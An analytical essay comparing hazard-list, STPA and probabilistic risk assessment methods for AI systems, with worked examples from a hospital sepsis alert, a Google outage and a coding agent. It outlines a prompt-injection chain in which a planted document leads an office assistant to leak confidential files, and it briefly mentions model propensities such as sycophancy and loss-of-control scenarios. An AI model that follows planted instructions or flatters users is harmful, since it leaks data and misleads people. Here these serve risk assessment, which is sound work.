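The stage axis needs separate values for evaluation, adaptation and retirement. Evaluation should be separate from deployment because a model under test may have different safeguards, surroundings and potential victims from a released one. Adaptation covers cases where another company fine-tunes a model or connects it to new tools. Each stage number should come with the name of an organisation, because one company often starts scoping when another deploys its model.

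The level axis needs at least one new value. AIHM's "AI system" level combines the model with the software around it, but different companies may supply them. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which combines a model with a separate content filter. If the filter fails, retraining the model is the wrong remedy. Splitting this level into model and system would make the distinction clear. Adding NIST's ecosystem level would cover harm across many organisations.

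The most useful fourth axis would be the kind of source. It could use the code's capabilities, propensities and affordances, and add inadequacies from Gipiškis and colleagues for ordinary faults such as overfitting. AIHM currently classifies both overfitting and the conduct of Anthropic's models as technical system hazards of the modelling stage, although they need different remedies. Developers can repair an inadequacy, but to address a propensity they have to retrain the model and keep monitoring it in situations where it might misbehave. They can restrict access to a dangerous capability, and they can remove an affordance by closing a connection or withdrawing a permission.

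Anthropic wanted the capture-the-flag exercises to measure the ability to break into computers, so removing that ability would have defeated their purpose. Only the propensity and the affordance could be changed. AIHM cannot record the ability, and adding a value for capabilities would require changing its definition of a hazard to include sources of harm in a system that works as intended.

The new axis would have unclear boundaries. A model may state falsehoods because it lacks the facts, which is an inadequacy, or because it tends to tell users what they want to hear, which is a propensity. A tester may not be able to tell which. People would also have to review the classification more often than AIHM's other labels, because an agent's affordances can change quickly. A customer can give an agent access to a company's email in a minute, perhaps without telling whoever maintains the hazard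 list.

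## Deriving hazards from the system instead of a list

More axes and entries would let AIHM cover more hazards, but some safety engineers have a more basic objection to lists. They argue that many accidents come from interactions between parts that each work as intended, so a team can check every part for faults and still miss these interactions.

### Accidents without a faulty part

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars and they couldn't drive off in port. The ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks arrived, although the cars, the devices and the ferries had all worked as intended.

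Their more serious example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft touched the ground. Sensors in the legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded, which was normal for these sensors, but nobody had included this in the software requirements. The software responded to a false signal and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

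Leveson and Thomas criticise methods such as FMEA, which analyse each part separately. These methods work if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together. Leveson and Thomas accept that this is close enough to true for older electromechanical equipment, but it is less true of systems with a lot of software. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) extends the point to AI, where a hazard can result even if every AI system involved operates exactly as its developers trained it to.

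The criticism applies only partly to AIHM. Its list includes the wrong degree of automation and the wrong degree of transparency to users, both of which concern how people and software work together. But a team using AIHM assesses the listed hazards one at a time, and nothing in the list would lead the team to ask whether a device and a ferry that are each sensible on their own could be hazardous in combination.

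### System-Theoretic Process Analysis, step by step

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for ways people and machines could fail to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not anything breaks.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to an early-warning system under development at a Dutch hospital. A simple statistical model estimates how likely a premature baby is to have late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, before clinicians suspect it. A clinician then decides whether to order a blood test and start treatment. The steps below use the paper's losses and one of its hazards, but some details are invented.

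The analysts first ask what the people involved could lose. Here the losses are a baby's life or health, clinicians' time, the physician's reputation and patients' privacy.

In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One example is the clinician misdiagnosing the baby. This definition is close to Khlaaf's, which treats a hazard as a condition. Most of AIHM's hazards, such as wrong labels, would appear only in the last step of STPA, as causes.

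The analysts draw a control structure, which is a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a machine. It takes control actions, receives feedback and has a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls. In the Mars lander example described by Thomas (2024), false feedback made the computer's process model show the spacecraft on the ground, so the computer disabled the thrusters while the spacecraft was still in the air.

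At the hospital, the clinician controls the baby's treatment by ordering tests and antibiotics. The feedback includes the baby's symptoms, the laboratory results and the software's alerts. Managers control the clinician through rules about using the alerts.

**Unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the analysts consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard.

| Way in which the action is unsafe | Example |
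|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it | The clinician orders no blood test for an infected baby |
| The controller takes it wrongly or when it is harmful | The clinician orders a test for the wrong baby |
| The timing or order is wrong | The clinician takes blood after starting antibiotics, which can hide the bacteria |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The clinician stops the antibiotics before the infection has gone |

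**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen. In STPA, the answers are called loss scenarios. The software might give no alert, perhaps because its training data included few babies like this one, so the clinician doesn't order a test. She might also ignore a correct alert after a week of false ones. Or she might order the test, but the order never reaches the laboratory.

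In one scenario, the system misses more infections even though no part of it is faulty. Suppose clinicians working without the software recognise 90% of infections in time, and the software detects 85%. If clinicians keep looking for symptoms as carefully as before, and their errors are independent of the software's, the two together miss only 1.5% (0.10 × 0.15). But if clinicians come to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the baby is well, they miss 15%, up from 10% without the software. A test of the software alone would show 85% detection in both cases.

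The analysts then turn the scenarios into requirements. For example, clinicians must order a test when symptoms suggest sepsis, even without an alert, and the screen must not make "no alert" look like an all-clear.

In practice, engineers often understand the control actions better than the feedback. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers describe a program that reduces a service's share of computing resources when the service uses less than its quota. In 2021, the program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota as its designers intended. Google delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody received a notice. The reduction then took effect and caused a major outage. The system had been in a hazardous state for weeks, long enough to prevent the outage if anyone had been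 looking for that state.

### Adapting the method to AI

Besides the sepsis alert, Rismani and colleagues studied a reinforcement learning program that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes and image generators that artists use to plan videos. For the sepsis alert, they relied mainly on a published paper and conversations with two of the system's builders. For the insulin program, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants, drawn from developers and artists. She carried out the analyses herself, checked the hazards with experts and against the literature, and had her co-authors review the results.

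"From Silos to Systems: Process-Oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems" found that the four steps of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) work for AI, counting the identification of losses and hazards as one step, though each step needs some adaptation. The paper presents these adaptations as a guideline called PHASE.

In the first step, they widened the definition of losses to include harms such as lost privacy, creativity or diversity. They also set the boundaries of their analysis around processes, such as preparing data or using the product, because developers control these but have little control over what a model learns.

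The second step allowed roles to change. The sepsis alert normally gives a clinician feedback. If the hospital requires clinicians to act on it, the alert becomes a controller, even though the software is the same.

The third step needed the least change. For the image generators, it yielded 22 unsafe control actions in preparing the training data, 16 in combining the model with its filters, and 9 in an artist's use of the product. Many of the 22 came from poor coordination between the team responsible for ethical requirements and the team building the product. For example, the first team might be too busy to deliver its filtering requirements on time, so the second would use old filters. AIHM has an entry for inadequate planning of performance requirements, but none for requirements that arrive after the work is done.

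The last step added scenarios in which retraining, updates or new uses change a system's abilities, but its safeguards don't keep up.

The image generators were the hardest systems to analyze. Developers could neither interpret nor directly control what the model did with a prompt, so drawing the system boundary around the model itself helped little. "Use of the product" was also too vague, because people can use an image generator for almost anything. The analysis therefore covered a single use, creating a storyboard for a client's video. A company with a general-purpose model would have to choose such uses one by one, and could miss the dangerous ones.

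The method also describes every relationship as control and feedback, which suits a clinician and a laboratory better than two colleagues who make a decision together. The results depend on the analyst, who can leave people out of the diagram, so Rismani and colleagues suggest having several different analysts do the work and comparing their results.

### Estimating the probability of harm

STPA shows how a loss could happen but not how likely it is. Nuclear and aerospace engineers estimate likelihood with probabilistic risk assessment, by tracing a chain of events to an accident and estimating the probability of each link. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to general-purpose AI.

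They start from a taxonomy with five levels. In the table, the hazard cluster is an invented example.

| Level | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aspect category | Capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances or impact domains | Impact domains |
| Aspect group | A major part of a category | Society |
| Aspect | A specific characteristic or area of impact | Infrastructure and institutions |
| Hazard cluster | Related hazards | Loss of energy supply |
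| Hazard | An individual hazard | AI causes a critical failure of the power grid |

The upper three levels are meant to cover everything, while the hazards listed at the bottom are only illustrations. Assessors use this list as a starting point and add their own hazards, using sources such as the AI Risk Repository and catalogues of cyberattack techniques.

Assessors have three ways to get from a general aspect to a specific hazard:

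- **Bottleneck analysis:** They imagine one aspect at the highest level plausible for this system, keep the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible.
- **Competence and incompetence:** They ask what could go wrong if the system did something harmful well, and what could go wrong if it did something useful badly. The first half covers harm from systems that work as planned, which AIHM's definition excludes.
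- **Interactions:** They consider pairs of aspects. Knowledge of computer security is more dangerous in a system that also has privileged access to a network.

Suppose the aspect is an office assistant's ability to manage its own store of documents. A hazard close to this aspect is an attacker planting a document with hidden instructions. The assistant later retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends confidential files to the attacker. Assessors can build this chain forwards from the aspect or backwards from the leaked files.

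They then estimate each link, given that the earlier ones have happened. If the chance that someone plants a document within a year is 20%, the chance that the assistant retrieves it is 50%, the chance that it obeys is 30%, and the chance that nobody stops the transfer is 50%, then

P(leak) = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015

or 1.5% a year. Test results can support individual links. If testers got the assistant to obey hidden instructions in 30% of their attempts, this is partial evidence for the third figure. The word "given" matters, because an attacker would probably write the document so that the assistant retrieves it often. An assessor who used the retrieval rate for ordinary documents would underestimate the risk.

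In Wisakanto and colleagues' method, assessors choose one of nine bands for likelihood and one of six for severity instead of giving exact figures. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. Each group of aspects gets the highest level among its scenarios, because an average could hide one catastrophic scenario among many mild ones. When assessors disagree, they compare their assumptions and use the highest estimate that remains after the discussion.

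Taking the highest value means that a team that examines more scenarios is likely to report a higher risk for the same system. Suppose ten scenarios all deserve a 5, and assessors have a 10% chance of overrating each one. The chance that they overrate at least one is 65% (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>), so the group will probably get a 6 or more. The method's output includes a count of scenarios at each severity and likelihood, which helps readers notice this effect.

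Researchers disagree about whether such numbers mean anything. Leveson and Thomas argue that probabilities suit random events, and that software errors and human decisions aren't random. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reject quantitative modelling for cases in which people lose control of an AI system, because no established scheme divides such cases into steps, no catastrophic case has happened yet, and tests of what models tend to do are still immature. They consider the numbers better founded for cyberattacks, where analysts have decades of data.

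Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the estimates are subjective and hard to validate. They argue that rough bands with written reasons are better than unstated guesses, and that "a mediocre answer to the right question" can be more useful than a precise answer to the wrong one. This seems right as long as people use the levels to compare scenarios and find weak assumptions. It would be a mistake to read the 1.5% above as a measurement.

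### The case for lists

Working from a list takes much less effort. Even a team that kept everything on AIHM's list would make only 40 assessments. Rismani and colleagues found 47 unsafe control actions for the image generators alone. Their guideline says it is usually easy to find two to five scenarios for each, which would give 94 to 235 scenarios to consider. The Google engineers report that analyzing one of their complex systems takes engineer-weeks, which they regard as relatively little effort. Google can spare that time, but a company with three developers may not be able to.

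STPA produces a lot of material even for a system with five components, and language models may reduce the work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them for the repetitive parts of the analysis. Somebody still has to check that the generated scenarios fit the real system, and a tired engineer may approve them too readily, as clinicians do with alerts.

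Lists also take less training to use. A data scientist can check for overfitting without knowing what a control structure is. Rismani and colleagues provide templates and a worked example, but still expect users of PHASE to have a basic familiarity with control-based reasoning.

An auditor can also check list-based work more easily. AIHM's users record why they dropped each hazard, so an auditor can easily see when an answer is missing, whereas spotting a missing controller in STPA requires knowing the organisation. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same documents. They see this as normal for such methods, which let others inspect analysts' judgements but don't remove them.

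### Which approach finds more hazards?

Leveson makes the strongest claim for STPA in the introduction to the STPA handbook, where she writes that in every evaluation it found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. In some comparisons, the system had already been in an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause. She adds that STPA took much less time and money. Leveson (2003) had earlier judged STPA more complete than a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures behind it.

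Hiding a real accident from the analysts is a good test because it checks whether a method finds something that matters. But the inventor of STPA summarised the results. The comparisons were also with fault trees, FMEA and similar techniques, so they don't show how STPA compares with a list of AI hazards, which a team can go through in an afternoon.

The evidence from AI is more limited. Before writing their guideline, Rismani and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on image generators and found STPA more structured and better at revealing hazards that arise from how a company organises its work. The Google engineers found hundreds of scenarios before any of them caused an outage, but they don't report how many a simpler method would have found.

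Carlucci and colleagues show that STPA alone can also be incomplete. They applied three system methods to an AI coding agent working inside a typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents. With the first, an analysis of the company's published plans, they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies, such as plans that named someone who could expand the agent's use but nobody who could reduce it. With STPA, they found that a correct intervention can come too late if monitoring is slow. With the third, which studies variation in everyday work, they found that safeguards can gradually weaken without any single failure. The company might have filled some of the gaps in private, so these findings show what the methods can detect but don't prove that any company has these problems.

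Counting hazards wouldn't settle the dispute, because AIHM entries and STPA scenarios are different units. One AIHM entry, such as data drift, can contribute to a dozen STPA scenarios, and a long list of scenarios may contain many trivial ones. A fairer test would apply the hidden-accident design to AI. Researchers could give several teams the plans of an AI system that later caused harm, have some teams use AIHM's list and others use STPA for the same number of hours, and check which teams found the cause.

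### A combined procedure

The methods fit together well because STPA starts from losses and works towards causes, while AIHM's list consists mostly of causes. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which concerns an AI tool for operators dealing with hydrogen leaks, also treats STPA as a complement to traditional hazard analysis.

For the sepsis alert, a combined procedure could look like this:

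1. The team drafts its losses from a catalogue of harms, as Rismani and colleagues recommend, and asks clinicians and parents what is missing.
2. It draws a simple control structure with three or four controllers, including the managers who decide how clinicians must use the alert.
3. It looks for unsafe control actions and scenarios, starting with those that could kill a baby.
4. For each scenario that involves the software, it goes through AIHM's list for possible causes. If an alert comes too late, the cause may be wrong labels, data drift or slow hardware. The entry's stage and mode then suggest when and how to check.
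5. It gives each cause to the controller who can act on it, whom the diagram identifies more precisely than AIHM's level does.
6. It goes through the rest of AIHM's list to catch anything the scenarios missed, and adds new kinds of cause, such as clinicians treating silence as an all-clear, to its own list for the next project.
7. It estimates probabilities only where they could change a decision, such as whether to pay for a second sensor.

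A team with little time could do the first three steps in a single meeting and use the list for the rest. The list alone may be enough for a spam filter. A system that can kill someone, or an agent with access to other people's computers, justifies the full analysis.

The team should return to the diagram whenever the control structure changes, even if the model doesn't. If the hospital started requiring a blood test after every alert, clinicians could no longer overrule a false one. The software's alerts would then determine which babies have their blood taken, even though no entry in AIHM's list would have changed.
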